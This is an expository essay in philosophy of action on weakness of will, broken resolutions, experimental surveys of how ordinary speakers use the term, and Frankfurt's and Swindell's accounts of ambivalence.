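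Besides the reversal itself, hyperbolic discounting may explain why someone makes her resolution early, while she still prefers the larger reward. It also helps explain her later regret, because the smaller reward seems less valuable once it is no longer right in front of her. Rioux, in *A Higher-Order Approach to Diachronic Continence*, describes the same pattern in people's judgments. Under temptation they conclude they should give in, and afterwards they return to their original view.

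But someone can change what she prefers without changing what she judges best. If the two always changed together, people who give in would never be akratic. Tenenbaum offered the gossiping lawyer as a case where this is hard to believe.

When the judgment does shift, something has to connect that shift with the change in preference. Liberman reports that Holton appeals to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes. The smoker expects to give in and dislikes thinking that she is about to do something she believes is worse, so she comes to believe that it isn't worse. This doesn't make her rational, but it lets her make sense of what she is doing.

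The formula also has no term for a resolution. On day 10, the smaller reward is worth 60 to the person in the example and the larger one is worth 50, whether or not she resolved on day 0 to wait. One would therefore expect her to take the smaller reward in either case, but people do sometimes keep their resolutions.

### How anyone holds out

Ainslie's explanation is that people treat today's choice as a sign of what they will do later, and make rules for themselves on that basis. Suppose the earlier choice between 60 and 100 comes up four times, ten days apart. On day 10, the four smaller rewards together are worth 60 + 20 + 12 + 8.6, or about 101. The four larger ones are worth 50 + 25 + 16.7 + 12.5, or about 104. If she thinks she is choosing for all four occasions at once, she will prefer to wait, even with the first smaller reward in front of her.

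She has to believe that today's choice will settle the others, and that belief may not be reasonable. In Holton's example, a smoker must believe both that she will quit for good if she resists this cigarette and that she never will if she doesn't. She has reason to doubt both, because refusing the first cigarette is often the easy part and many people quit only after several attempts.

Holton's more basic objection is that keeping a resolution usually feels like a struggle and takes effort. If people kept their resolutions because the desire to do so was stronger, one desire would simply win out over another. He thinks the effort goes into refusing to reconsider. To reconsider a resolution is to suspend it and ask afresh what to do, and someone who does this under temptation is very likely to revise it. He compares this to taking the bolts off a sluice just to feel the force of the water.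 It is safer to rehearse the resolution, which means reminding oneself of it, and perhaps of the reasons for it, without treating the question as open.

Holton points out that reconsidering a resolution takes several steps, which makes it easier to avoid than a single thought. If someone asks you not to think of the number two, you will fail, but you can easily avoid working out a long multiplication. Similarly, a smoker who can't keep the thought of a cigarette out of her mind may still be able to stop before she has gone through the case for having one.

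Walter Mischel's experiments with young children give this some support. The children could ring a bell to get one cookie immediately, or wait for an adult to come in and get two. Mischel expected seeing the reward to help them wait, but children who could see either the one cookie or the two did much worse. The successful children covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. Some occasionally repeated to themselves that they were waiting for two cookies. Holton takes this to be rehearsal, and suggests that the sight of the cookies made the other children reconsider. That fits the results, but the cookies might also have been harder to resist simply because seeing them made the children hungrier.

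Holton's further claim, that will-power is a separate faculty that tires like a muscle, has weaker support. He relied on studies of "ego depletion", including one in which people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on a set of puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that researchers have increasingly questioned this model. Holton himself had called the evidence insecure, and he acknowledged that these studies did not show that will-power works by blocking reconsideration. That part of his theory could therefore be right even if the muscle model is wrong.

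### Whether the second intention helps

Liberman asks why an intention not to reconsider should be any safer from temptation than the intention it is meant to protect. Other philosophers had raised this worry, and she turned it into an argument. The argument depends on the principle that if a person seems to have a reason to pursue an end, and sees only one rational way to achieve it, she will seem to have an equally strong reason to take that way. Suppose a woman has resolved not to eat sweets and someone offers her a doughnut.

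1. Temptation makes it seem to her that she has a reason to eat the doughnut.
2. She can make sense of eating it only if she does so on purpose, so she seems to have a reason to intend to eat it.
3. She cannot rationally intend both to eat it and not to eat it, so she seems to have a reason to give up her intention not to.
4. She cannot rationally give up that intention without reconsidering it, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider.
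5. She intends not to reconsider, and it would be irrational to do so while still intending not to. So she seems to have a reason to give up this second intention as well.
6. To give it up rationally, she must first reconsider it, so she seems to have a reason to do that too.

The temptation therefore threatens the second intention as much as the first. Adding a third intention to protect the second would not help, because the same argument would apply to it. Liberman does not think that will-power solves the problem either. If the woman has too little of it to maintain her first intention, there is no general reason to expect that she will have more for the second, since both serve the same goal. Liberman concludes that the second intention does not reliably help people keep their resolutions, not that they never keep them.

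Holton's best reply is probably that people who keep their resolutions do not go through these steps. He holds that not reconsidering has to be an unreflective habit, since anyone deciding whether to reconsider has in effect already begun. The woman in the example works out what she would have to do to eat the doughnut rationally, whereas someone with the right habits says "no, thank you" and goes on talking. But if this is how people keep their resolutions, the habit seems to be protecting them, and it is unclear what the second intention contributes.

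Liberman proposes that a resolution consists of an intention and a *desire* not to reconsider it. This blocks step 5, because acting against a desire is not irrational. A person who wants to spend the day at the beach can rationally go to work. Her proposal also explains why resolutions vary in strength. Someone who resolves not to drink at a party but hardly cares about sticking to it may give in to a dull lager, while someone who cares a great deal probably won't give in even to an excellent beer.

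*Resolution and Resolve* (2023) objects to both views, arguing that temptation brings a person's reasons for giving in so vividly to mind that neither a second-order intention nor a second-order desire will be enough. Liberman's view faces a further difficulty. The desire she proposes escapes the argument because one can rationally act against it, but for the same reason it seems a weak safeguard. The woman with the doughnut can reopen the question even after telling herself that she would have preferred not to.

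### Whether holding out is reasonable

Even if people can keep their resolutions, it is not obvious that they should once they no longer think it best. Holton describes a young, healthy smoker who has good reason to give up soon. Smoking a cigarette this morning will do her no noticeable harm and would start her day well. She has no reason to go without it if she has resolved to stop next week, but smoking it seems unreasonable if she has resolved to stop today. Apparently, then, she can give herself a reason to do something just by deciding to do it. Bratman called this "bootstrapping" and thought it unacceptable.

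Holton answers that her resolution gives her a reason not to *reconsider*, which is different from a reason not to smoke. People who are disposed not to reopen such questions when tempted generally do better, so it is reasonable to have that disposition and act on it. If she does reconsider, the resolution is only one consideration among others and may not outweigh the appeal of the cigarette. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* (2025) defends the more direct answer that a resolution gives a person a new reason to act, much as a promise does.

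Ginet suggests a way of telling which resolutions deserve this protection by comparing an ordinary resolution with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. In the puzzle, someone offers you a fortune if on Monday you form the intention to drink a toxin on Wednesday. The toxin will make you ill, but he will pay you on Tuesday, whether or not you go on to drink it. By Wednesday you will have nothing to gain from drinking it, so you will want to change your mind, and you can see on Monday that you will be right to. The smoker can also see on New Year's Eve that she may come to favour a cigarette, but she regards that future judgment as a mistake. She therefore has a reason to hope that she will not reconsider, which you lack in the toxin case.

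This helps, but a judgment that looks mistaken in advance may not be. Rioux points out that some judgments people make under temptation are proper responses to new considerations. If the smoker's father dies on 8 January, she may be right to think this is the wrong week to quit, even though she would have thought the same if she had only been looking for an excuse.

### Tenenbaum's defence of the older view

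Tenenbaum thinks philosophers did not need a new account of weakness of will, because whenever breaking a resolution is irrational, the person is also acting against her better judgment. He first describes a man with anorexic tendencies who has resolved never to eat dessert, although desserts would do him no harm. When someone serves him one, he reconsiders, decides he should enjoy himself more and stop being a slave to the scale, and eats it. He has given in to the very inclination he resolved to resist, and there is nothing wrong with his doing so. Holton can agree, since he too thinks people may reasonably give up a bad resolution.

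Tenenbaum then considers a man who really is weak-willed in dropping his resolution. The man has noticed that he deliberates badly with a dessert in front of him, and has concluded that he should not rely on his thinking at such moments. If he now talks himself into eating it, he may be following his judgment about the dessert, but he is going against his judgment about when to trust himself, which is akrasia of the traditional kind. Tenenbaum also describes a former heavy drinker who judges that he should never drink again but forms no special intention to defeat temptation. If he has a beer at a party, he seems irrational in exactly the same way as someone who did form such an intention.

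The last example does show that a person can act akratically without breaking a resolution, but Holton never denied that akrasia exists. The argument about trusting oneself is a stronger objection to his view, but it works only while the man still believes, with the fork in his hand, that he should not rely on his present thinking. He might rationalise that belief away by telling himself that he is usually unreliable around desserts but is thinking quite clearly tonight. Tenenbaum says that the man is still weak-willed if he revises the belief without good reason. That seems right, but the man is no longer acting against a judgment he holds at the time, as akrasia requires. To include him, Tenenbaum has to count the unreasonable revision of a judgment as weakness of will, which is very close to what Holton says about resolutions.

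*Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) offers a different defence of the tradition, drawing on Aristotle. It treats akrasia as the basic failure and a broken resolution as an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it. This fits the smoker, who makes resolutions because she knows she tends to act against her judgment, but not Rosemary, who went against her judgment in forming the intention to have the operation.

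### Two places to fail

In *Receptivity and the Will*, Edward Hinchman distinguishes two ways a person can fail to act on her own judgment. In what he calls "incontinence", she judges that she should do one thing but chooses to do another. In what he calls "weakness", she chooses in line with her judgment but then fails to carry out her intention, although she has neither forgotten it nor changed her mind. Liberman draws a similar distinction, and step 5 of her argument relies on the claim that the second kind of failure is also irrational.

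Hinchman uses "weakness" more narrowly than Holton does. The smoker on 9 January reconsidered her resolution and revised it. Hinchman agrees that people who do this unreasonably often deserve criticism, but he is more puzzled by those who fail to follow through *without* reconsidering. He imagines someone in the first week of a diet whose mother-in-law serves her cherry pie with ice cream. If the dieter decides that this was the wrong week to start, she has changed her plan, for better or worse. But she might take a second helping without reconsidering, while still intending to diet.

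Hinchman attributes both breaks to the irrational self-mistrust described earlier. If the dieter has grounds to doubt the self who planned the diet, she ought to reconsider whether to follow it. She neither reconsiders nor trusts her plan enough to act on it. Hinchman admits that it may be impossible for her to tell from the experience whether she failed to carry out her intention or quickly formed a new one against her judgment. This is one of his reasons for wanting a single explanation of both breaks.

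### Lapsing with a clear head

In a 2006 article described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, McIntyre argues that when a person breaks a resolution, a technique she tried for managing herself has failed. This failure is always a defect of a kind, even in the person who gives up the two-day water fast. But it isn't always serious enough to call the person irrational, and the water-faster would be far more irrational if he carried on.

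She then compares two smokers who resolved to quit and who both light up on 9 January. One still thinks that she shouldn't. The other has persuaded herself that a cigarette is the best thing for her tonight. If akrasia is always irrational, as philosophers have traditionally held, only the first smoker is irrational in this way, because only she is acting against her present judgment. On this view, the second smoker's worst fault is that her technique for quitting failed. It would follow that people about to lapse can make themselves more rational by finding an excuse.

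McIntyre finds this implausible. She argues that it is usually rationally better to lapse with a clear head than to rationalise, and that staying clear-headed under strong temptation can be "a modest accomplishment". The first smoker has broken her resolution but still believes she should keep it, so she can try again tomorrow without having to convince herself first. The second smoker has lost both her resolution and, at least for the evening, the judgment behind it.

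Someone who changes his mind under temptation is not always rationalising. The man who ate the dessert, for example, had come to see his situation more accurately, and he would have been worse off eating it while still believing he shouldn't.

The second smoker is also harder for a friend to help. The friend could appeal only to what the smoker thought on New Year's Eve, and she would reply that she has changed her mind. This doesn't settle which of the two judgments the friend ought to respect.

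## What ordinary speakers call weakness of will

Holton had no survey to support him when he first claimed that ordinary speakers use "weakness of will" for broken resolutions. Holton and May recall that philosophers at the time studied ordinary concepts by reflecting on them and casually questioning colleagues, friends and students. Several researchers have since surveyed people outside philosophy, usually by telling them a short story and asking whether the person in it displays weakness of will. The answers do not fit Holton's original claim, but they are not much closer to the older view, which equates weakness of will with akrasia.

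### Mele's students and Joe the smoker

Alfred Mele published the first of these surveys in a 2010 paper, *Weakness of Will and Akrasia*. He first asked university students what "weakness of will" meant to them. Eleven students, about 15 per cent, mentioned doing something one knew or believed one should not do. Only one mentioned doing something one had chosen, decided, intended or resolved not to do. In a second study, students chose between two descriptions, each illustrated by someone who goes to a party instead of studying. Forty-nine per cent preferred "doing something you believed or knew you shouldn't do", 33 per cent preferred "doing something you decided or intended not to do", and 18 per cent thought neither was more accurate.

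These results count against Holton's claim about how people would explain the expression, but they are weaker evidence of what people mean by it. More than four in five of the students who gave definitions mentioned neither kind of failure, and Holton and May point out that people are better at recognising when a word applies than at stating the rule they follow. For the same reason, linguists ask native speakers whether a sentence sounds right rather than for a theory of grammar.

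Mele then told students about Joe, who has smoked for forty years. On New Year's Eve, Joe judges that it would be best to smoke his last cigarette that night. His wife asks whether this is his New Year's resolution, and he says "Not yet", because he hasn't decided to quit and will have to psych himself up to do it. He never decides, and he lights a cigarette minutes after waking the next morning. Joe acts against his judgment but apparently breaks no resolution. Even so, 80 per cent of the students agreed that he "displays some weakness of will", and 16 per cent disagreed.

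Mele also tested the negated statement, that Joe "does not display any weakness of will". Anyone who accepts the first statement should reject this one, so about 80 per cent should have disagreed with it. Only 58 per cent did, and 38 per cent agreed. When he asked a yes-or-no question instead, 73 per cent said that Joe did display some weakness of will.

Holton and May find this mismatch worrying, and they have two further doubts. First, Joe knows that deciding will be hard and seems to be preparing himself for it, so some readers may have thought that he had resolved to decide and then broken *that* resolution. Second, a person could accept a claim of "some weakness of will" while thinking that broken resolutions matter far more. Both points are fair, but a majority went against Holton's original claim in all three versions. Mele concluded that either failure is enough for weakness of will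 in the ordinary sense.

### Four stories and a skydiver

To separate the two failures properly, May ran an experiment with a two-by-two design, in which the person in the story either does or does not act against a judgment, and either does or does not break a resolution. Each of 97 participants from around the University of California, Santa Barbara read one of four stories:

- Newman's doctor has warned him that he may die of a heart attack unless he loses weight. He thinks it best to diet and plans to. Two weeks later a colleague brings in doughnuts, and he eats one of each of his favourites. He goes against both his judgment and his resolution.
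- Christabel, a happily married Victorian lady, thinks that an affair would be wrong and probably disastrous. She plans one anyway and goes through with it, against her judgment but in line with her plan.
- Rocky has promised his mother never to play tackle football. He thinks it best not to play but decides to, then stays away because he is afraid. Like Rosemary at the clinic, he breaks his resolution and ends up doing what he judges best.
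- Kima, who doesn't much care about her husband's feelings, thinks it best to seduce a colleague and does so. She goes against neither a judgment nor a resolution.

Participants rated a statement such as "Newman displays weakness of will in eating the donuts" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.57 for Newman, 4.29 for Christabel, 4.19 for Rocky and 3.08 for Kima.

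Each failure added between 1.1 and 1.4 points, whether or not the other was present. If either failure were enough, as Mele held, Christabel and Rocky would have scored nearly as high as Newman. If only broken resolutions counted, Rocky would have scored well above Christabel. Holton and May concluded that weakness of will is a "cluster" or "prototype" concept, meaning that several features count towards applying it, none is sufficient by itself, and people apply it most confidently when the features occur together.

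The averages do not quite establish this. An average near 4 could mean that most people found the case borderline or that they disagreed with one another. Half the participants agreed that Christabel was weak-willed, 33 per cent disagreed, and only 17 per cent chose the midpoint. For Rocky, the figures were 50, 27 and 23 per cent. Most people therefore took a side, as we would also expect if different people used the expression differently.

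Besides the two failures, the stories also differed in subject, since two were about adultery, one about a diet and one about a promise. A second experiment therefore used a single character, Carl, who longs to go skydiving but accepts his doctor's advice that it would be best not to. In one version he resolves not to go and then gives in to his friends. In another he resolves to go despite his judgment, and jumps although he is terrified. In a third he makes the same resolution but is too scared to leave the plane. In the last he resolves to stay at home and does. The participants were 274 undergraduates at three universities.

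| What the person goes against | First experiment | Skydiving experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgment only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Both failures again affected the scores. Breaking a resolution now seemed to matter somewhat more, though the gap between the two middle cases was not statistically significant. Surprisingly, scores fell in every row. Even the Carl who broke his resolution and went against his judgment averaged only 4.01. The most common answer about him was 6, but a sizeable group answered 2. Mele suggested that people may hesitate to call a man weak for jumping out of a plane. That cannot be the whole explanation, because scores also fell for the two versions in which Carl never jumps.

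Holton and May suspected the drop had to do with morality, since there is nothing particularly wrong with skydiving. They tested this on 117 students with stories about Phil, who resolves to stay in and read, thinks this would be better, and goes out with his friends instead. Phil is either studying French texts for a class or Nazi texts for a neo-Nazi group. His friends either have a pizza and watch a film, or drink too much and pick fights with immigrant children. The French student scored 5.23 when he watched the film and 5.73 when he joined the fights. The neo-Nazi scored 4.89 and 5.52. People were more inclined to see weakness of will when Phil ended up doing something bad, but whether his resolution had been a bad one made no significant difference.

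This explains only part of the drop. A bad action raised Phil's score by about half a point, but Newman's and Carl's scores differ by more than one and a half. And the Phil who skips his French reading for a pizza, a harmless lapse, still scored well above Carl. Something else about the skydiving stories must have made people reluctant to attribute weakness of will. The paper acknowledges that its second experiment did not fully answer the objection about mismatched stories, and that breaking a diet is hardly immoral. It presents the cluster account as a tentative proposal that a few experiments cannot settle.

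### Reasonableness, addiction and bad behaviour

Later studies looked at features that neither side had emphasised. Doucet and Turri report in *Non-Psychological Weakness of Will* that James Beebe found in 2013 that people consider how reasonable the abandoned resolution was and how reasonable the later action was. This supports the part of Holton's definition that excuses people who have good reason to give up a resolution. Beebe's results also suggested that either failure is enough, as Mele had said. His participants were also willing to call people weak-willed for acting on an addiction, and their answers did not change significantly when the addiction was more serious. Philosophers who contrast weakness of will with compulsion, as Watson did, might have expected people not to use the term in the worst cases.

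*The evaluative nature of the folk concepts of weakness and strength* (Sousa and Mauro, 2014) reports the most striking departure from both theories. In one story, a professional assassin has doubts about killing, judges it best to carry on, resolves to do so, and kills. He follows both his judgment and his resolution, yet half the participants called him weak-willed and only 15 per cent credited him with strength of will. In the reverse case, someone breaks an immoral resolution by doing the right thing, and 60 per cent denied that he was weak-willed.

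Sousa and Mauro suggest that such participants assume everyone knows "deep inside" that it is best to act morally. If so, they think the assassin acts against his own judgment, and the traditional account of the concept still holds. But these participants would then be attributing their own judgment to him, even though he rejects it in the story.

Doucet and Turri doubted that hidden judgments explain such answers. They described a student, Peter, who has never cared about his classes and has committed to never studying for a test. He goes to a party the night before a test and fails the test. Although nearly all of the 33 participants saw that he had kept his commitment, 14 agreed that he displayed weakness of will.

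To find out why, they compared activities that people associate with weakness of will with others that they don't. Jesse either keeps drinking when he will clearly end up very drunk, or keeps adding cards to a house of cards that will clearly collapse. Participants tended to agree in both cases that he knew continuing was bad for him, but they rated his weakness of will at 5.10 for the drinking and 3.39 for the cards. The difference therefore does not seem to depend on what they thought he knew. This is weaker evidence against hidden judgments than it may appear, because Jesse could know that continuing was bad for him and still, like Jimmy with his mousse, think it better overall.

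In a follow-up, 128 participants rated how much they agreed that Jesse had gone "against his true self", which is closer to the suggestion about what people know deep inside. On average they disagreed, even about the drinking (3.58), although they still called him weak-willed for it (5.03). Beliefs about his true self accounted for only a small part of the difference between drinking and stacking cards.

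Two more experiments tested factors further removed from the person's state of mind. In one, 61 people rated how weak-willed someone is for never having made a certain commitment, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 5.75 for commitments such as studying for exams, avoiding drugs and exercising, and 3.39 for commitments such as learning chess and avoiding spicy food. In the other, Peter goes to a party against his judgment or after abandoning his resolution, and then gets either 100 or 30 per cent on his test. Almost everyone thought him weak-willed, but they were more emphatic when he failed, even though the result came after the action.

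Doucet and Turri propose that people use "weakness of will" for failures of self-control, which come in two forms. A person may fail to keep her commitments, or she may fail to form the ones that her long-term goals require. The second form fits someone who wants a degree but has never committed to studying. For it to fit the Peter who despises academic success, people must assume that he shares their goals deep down. That assumption is hard to distinguish from attributing to him the hidden attitudes that the experiments were meant to exclude.

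### One concept or two

The cluster may exist only in the averages. In *Is a Bad Will a Weak Will?*, Rosas, Bermúdez and Gutiérrez Cabrera repeated the two-by-two design with 710 students and added the morality of the action as a third factor. In their story, Rodrigo has won enough money to pay for his friend Alenka's life-saving treatment, but he will inherit her savings if she dies. The eight versions vary what he judges best, what he resolves and what he does. The students also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. The researchers classed students who solved none as intuitive and those who solved two or three as reflective, and excluded those who solved one.

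In the two groups together, both failures again raised the ratings. Among the reflective students, only broken resolutions had a significant effect, and it made no significant difference whether Rodrigo acted well or badly. The intuitive students gave middling scores whenever he let Alenka die, whether or not he had acted against his own judgment or resolution. When he saved her, their ratings were 2.24 out of 10 if he had meant to all along, and between 5 and 6 if he had judged it better to let her die, resolved to let her die, or both. Rosas and colleagues conclude that intuitive people treat a weak will as a bad will, that reflective people treat it as one that breaks resolutions, and that the cluster may be an artefact of pooling the two groups.

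The contrast is probably less sharp than that. Among reflective students, acting against a judgment raised the average in all four possible comparisons, by about 0.8 points, while breaking a resolution raised it by about 2.2. The smaller effect was not statistically significant, but that does not rule it out. Among intuitive students, the overall effect of breaking a resolution only just missed significance. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the test may measure skill with numbers as much as willingness to reflect. Still, their results suggest that Holton's original claim describes some speakers fairly well.

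Heris (2019), in *The ordinary concept of weakness of will*, reaches a similar view on different grounds, arguing from developmental psychology that the understanding of intentions comes earlier and is more fundamental to the concept. But adults may use the expression to mean something other than what children understand first.

### What a survey can settle

These experiments give good evidence that people use the expression "weakness of will" for both failures, and that some also use it for conduct they simply disapprove of. A philosopher who claims to be analysing the ordinary concept has to take that into account. But Christabel would still be acting against her judgment, and Rocky would still be abandoning his decision, even if nobody called them weak-willed. Neil Levy, reviewing Mele's *Backsliding*, accordingly calls the dispute with Holton terminological. The two failures may involve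 different psychological mechanisms, and knowing what most people call them does not help to explain either.

Everyday ideas about self-control can also be a poor guide to how people manage themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites studies from 2022 and 2023 in which people thought of self-control mainly as resisting temptation in the moment. Other evidence suggests that people may do better by planning ahead and arranging their surroundings so that they face less temptation.

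None of these researchers seems to have asked about an ambivalent person. Joe has not decided to quit, but he has concluded that he should. The characters in the stories by Sousa and Mauro come closest, since they feel drawn both to the moral and to the immoral course, but they settle on one before they act. Rosas and colleagues deliberately removed any suggestion of hesitation from their own story. Someone who "has never committed" to exercising might be torn about it, but she might equally have given it no thought, or be firmly against it. (When Holton and May write "ambivalent", they mean participants who chose the midpoint of the scale.)

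We therefore do not know whether ordinary speakers would call Swindell's man weak-willed for letting another year go by without choosing between children and his career. Some might, since people readily treated the lack of a commitment about exams or drugs as weakness. But most people think they know which commitment a sensible person would make in those cases, and few would say they know this in his case.

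## Ambivalence as having no settled position

The man who cannot choose between children and his career has not broken a resolution or acted against his judgment, so theories of weakness of will do not cover him. Most of what philosophers say about people like him goes back to Harry Frankfurt, who discussed ambivalence in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) and "The Faintest Passion" (1992). Frankfurt thought an ambivalent person has not settled where he stands on his own desires.

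### Taking a side

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, describes desires as raw material that people find in themselves. They usually accept a desire without noticing, but sometimes they refuse it. In his most extreme example, a father who loves his son suddenly finds that he wants to kill him. The desire is real, and firing a pistol would satisfy it, but Frankfurt denies that the father has even a weak reason to fire. In his view, a desire gives a person a problem rather than a reason, and the person must either accept the desire and give it some place among his priorities, however low, or refuse it any place at all.

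The father is in conflict with one of his desires, but he is not ambivalent, because he is entirely against it. Frankfurt says much the same about temptation. In a passage that Swindell quotes, he distinguishes someone in conflict with forces "outside" him from someone who "himself is divided". The smoker who treats her craving as an outlaw has taken a side against it, whereas the man has no desire that he rejects in this way.

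Frankfurt's account of giving in to a desire does not quite fit akrasia. He writes that the outlaw desire overpowers the person and moves her against her will. This describes compulsion well, but the akratic smoker lights up freely and intentionally. Like the person Frankfurt describes, though, she had taken a side before she lit the cigarette.

### The two conditions

Ventham and Coninx, in *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, quote the definition from "The Faintest Passion". Ambivalence consists of conflicting tendencies of the will, conscious or unconscious, that meet two conditions:

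1. They are inherently opposed, and do not conflict merely because of the circumstances.
2. Both are internal to the person's will, so that he is not passive towards either.

Ventham and Coninx illustrate the first condition with someone who wants a scoop of pistachio ice cream and a scoop of lemon sorbet but can afford only one. Her desires conflict only because she is short of money. If someone wants his brother to succeed and also wants him to fail, no change of circumstances could satisfy both desires.

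The second condition excludes the father with the pistol and the smoker who disowns her craving, but it sets no minimum for how much a desire must matter to the person. Frankfurt allows that we can be quite willing to act on an idle wish to flick away a crumb, though we would not mind losing the wish. Justin Coates, whose view Ventham and Coninx summarise, thinks the desires must be so central to who the person is that she has to give up something deeply meaningful however the conflict ends. Rodogno, in *Attachments and the moral psychology of internal conflicts*, similarly argues that we can understand a person's inner conflict only by reference to her attachments. These stricter views are closer to ordinary usage, since hardly anyone would call a person ambivalent about a crumb. But people can also fail to reach a conclusion about small matters, so the contrast with akrasia does not depend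 on how much the desires matter.

The first condition causes more difficulty, because Swindell's man fails it. His two desires conflict because his time is limited and small children need a lot of it. With a less demanding job or a grandmother nearby to help, he might satisfy both. Agamemnon fails it too. He wants to spare his daughter and save his men, and these desires conflict only because the gods have made his men's safety depend on her death.

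Redescribing the man's conflict could make it meet the condition, but then the condition would exclude almost nothing. He wants to act on his wish for children and also wants not to act on it, because of what it would do to his career, and those two desires are inherently opposed. The ice cream case can be redescribed in the same way. The customer wants to buy the pistachio and also wants not to buy it, because then she could not afford the sorbet.

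The condition seems too strict, at least when the question is whether someone has reached a conclusion. The man has not reached one, regardless of whether logic or the length of the day prevents him from having both lives. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a conflict that depends on circumstances may end when they change. If the man's employer offered him a four-day week, he might no longer have to choose, but no such offer could help the man who wants his brother both to succeed and to fail.

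### What ends ambivalence

Frankfurt called the opposite of ambivalence "wholeheartedness". In a 2004 passage that Ventham and Coninx quote, he says that ambivalence can end without either conflicting desire weakening. The person only has to become "finally and unequivocally clear" about which side they are on. They are then wholeheartedly behind one desire and "not at all behind the other".

Suppose the man comes to see that he is on the side of having children, while his ambition still keeps him awake at night. According to Frankfurt, he is no longer ambivalent, and his ambition is now something he has to resist. It also follows that an akratic person can be wholehearted. The smoker may be completely clear that she is against smoking and still smoke, because knowing where she stands does not guarantee that she will act on it. She need not be enthusiastic about quitting either. Swindell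 quotes Frankfurt, who describes wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction with oneself that involves only "an absence of restlessness or resistance".

Frankfurt changed his mind about how people come to identify with a desire, a change that Holton (2009) traces in *Identification*, a set of lecture notes. At first, Frankfurt explained identification through higher-order desires, so that the smoker identifies with her wish to quit because she wants to have that wish. But it was unclear why a desire should be more truly her own just because it is about another desire. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness", he appealed to decisions instead. He compared the torn person to someone who keeps checking a sum until she decides that she has checked enough and commits to the answer, expecting that further checks would confirm it. A torn person can similarly decide in favour of one desire, and the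 rejected desire becomes an outlaw.

Holton points out that a series of such decisions may not produce a consistent position. Suppose that the man also wants to travel, and that he decides for children over career, for career over travel, and for travel over children. He has made three decisions and still has no coherent ranking. It does not help much to say that he banishes the losing desire each time, because the result then depends on where he starts:

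- If he first compares children with career, he banishes career, and travel then beats children.
- If he first compares career with travel, he banishes travel, and children then beat career.
- If he first compares travel with children, he banishes children, and career then beats travel.

As Holton reads him, Frankfurt had come to think by "The Faintest Passion" that nobody could avoid ambivalence by an act of will. His later lectures suggest that this is because people do not directly control everything they care about and cannot start or stop loving something just by choosing to. This later view seems right. The man could sign up for the post abroad without becoming any clearer about which side he is on, so a decision is weak evidence that someone's ambivalence has ended.

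Comparing the value of the two lives might not end it either. Frankfurt observes that we recognise many things as valuable but reasonably take no interest in them, because they do not fit into our lives. If the man concluded that bringing up children is, in general, finer than running a department, he would have another consideration to weigh, but he might still lack a better judgment about what *he* should do.

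### Swindell's two decision points

Swindell objects that Frankfurt conflates identifying with a desire and *willing* it. To will a desire is to want it to be the one that moves you on a particular occasion. In some passages, Frankfurt describes the ambivalent person as undecided about whether to be for or against a desire. In others, he advises ambivalent people to "give up trying to have things both ways" and find some order among their desires. That advice seems to be for people who have already accepted the desires and only have to rank them.

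Swindell uses the ambiguity to distinguish two decision points. At the first, a person decides whether to accept a desire or outlaw it. At the second, she decides which of her accepted desires should move her now. She is ambivalent if she fails to decide at either point. If she decides but then acts otherwise, she shows what Swindell calls weakness of will, which is close to akrasia. Swindell illustrates each case with a version of the same example, eating ice cream for dinner.

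| Decision point | Ambivalence | Weakness of will |
|---|---|---|
| Is this desire one of mine? | She cannot decide whether to give the desire for ice cream any place among her motives. | She has rejected the desire, but she eats the ice cream. |
| Which of my desires should move me tonight? | She accepts both this desire and her desire to be healthy, but cannot decide between them. | She wants the desire for health to move her tonight, but she eats the ice cream. |

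The would-be father is stuck at the second point, since he accepts both his desires but cannot rank them. He would be stuck at the first if, say, he suspected that he wanted children only because his parents kept asking about them, and could not decide whether to take that desire seriously.

Agamemnon is at the second point too. In the speech Swindell quotes from Aeschylus, he asks whether to fail his ships and his people or let his daughter's blood flow on his own hands, not whether to disown his love for her or his concern for his men. Frankfurt seems to have agreed, since he wrote elsewhere that both motives were defining elements of Agamemnon's nature.

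Swindell also describes a patient, Mr. X, who was paralysed from the neck down in a car accident at 70. He had to decide whether to stay on a ventilator or have it withdrawn and die. His family, his doctors and an ethicist talked with him over several weeks, but he did not know what he wanted. He identified both with his desire to live and with his desire not to live in that condition. Swindell calls this "paralyzing" ambivalence, because Mr. X never settled on either desire. It is more severe than the residual ambivalence of someone who has decided but still feels drawn to the other option.

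A person can settle part of a question and remain ambivalent about the rest. Swindell imagines someone who has ruled out spending the afternoon at the bookstore but cannot decide between the beach and the park. The would-be father may likewise be certain that he does not want to give up both children and career for a life of leisure.

David Svolba replied to Swindell in the same journal in 2011, in "Swindell, Frankfurt, and ambivalence". Frankfurt seems to have recognized the distinction, at least in part. According to Holton's notes, "Identification and Wholeheartedness" already covers both conflicts over which desire to act on first and conflicts over whether to act on a desire at all. The rejected desire becomes an outlaw only in the second kind of conflict. Frankfurt's later lectures also distinguish giving a desire low priority from giving it no priority at all.

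Swindell does have a point about how Frankfurt applies this to ambivalence. Frankfurt says that a person who resolves ambivalence ends up "not at all behind" the losing desire. That may be right for someone who cannot decide whether to accept a desire, but it is too strong for the would-be father's case. He could conclude that he should have children without disowning his ambition, which he would gladly have pursued if he had had the time.

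If so, we can tell whether someone has reached a conclusion by asking whether she has settled what to do, not whether she still identifies with the option she is not taking. At both of Swindell's decision points, the weak-willed person acts against a conclusion she has reached, whereas the ambivalent person has not reached one.

Swindell adds that different kinds of ambivalence may need different remedies. A man who suspects that his wish for children is really his parents' wish might begin by asking what he thinks of it when they are not around. That would not help the man in her example, who has already accepted both of his desires. He needs to rank them or find a way of living in which they conflict less.

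### Indifference and mixed feelings

People may also reach no conclusion because they do not care. Swindell's example is Meursault, the narrator of Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*. He desires Marie, but when she asks whether he loves her, he tells her that the question doesn't mean anything but that he doesn't think he does. A little later she laughs, and he kisses her. Meursault has desires, but he neither endorses nor rejects them and does not care which prevails. Swindell, following Frankfurt, calls this "wanton indifference".

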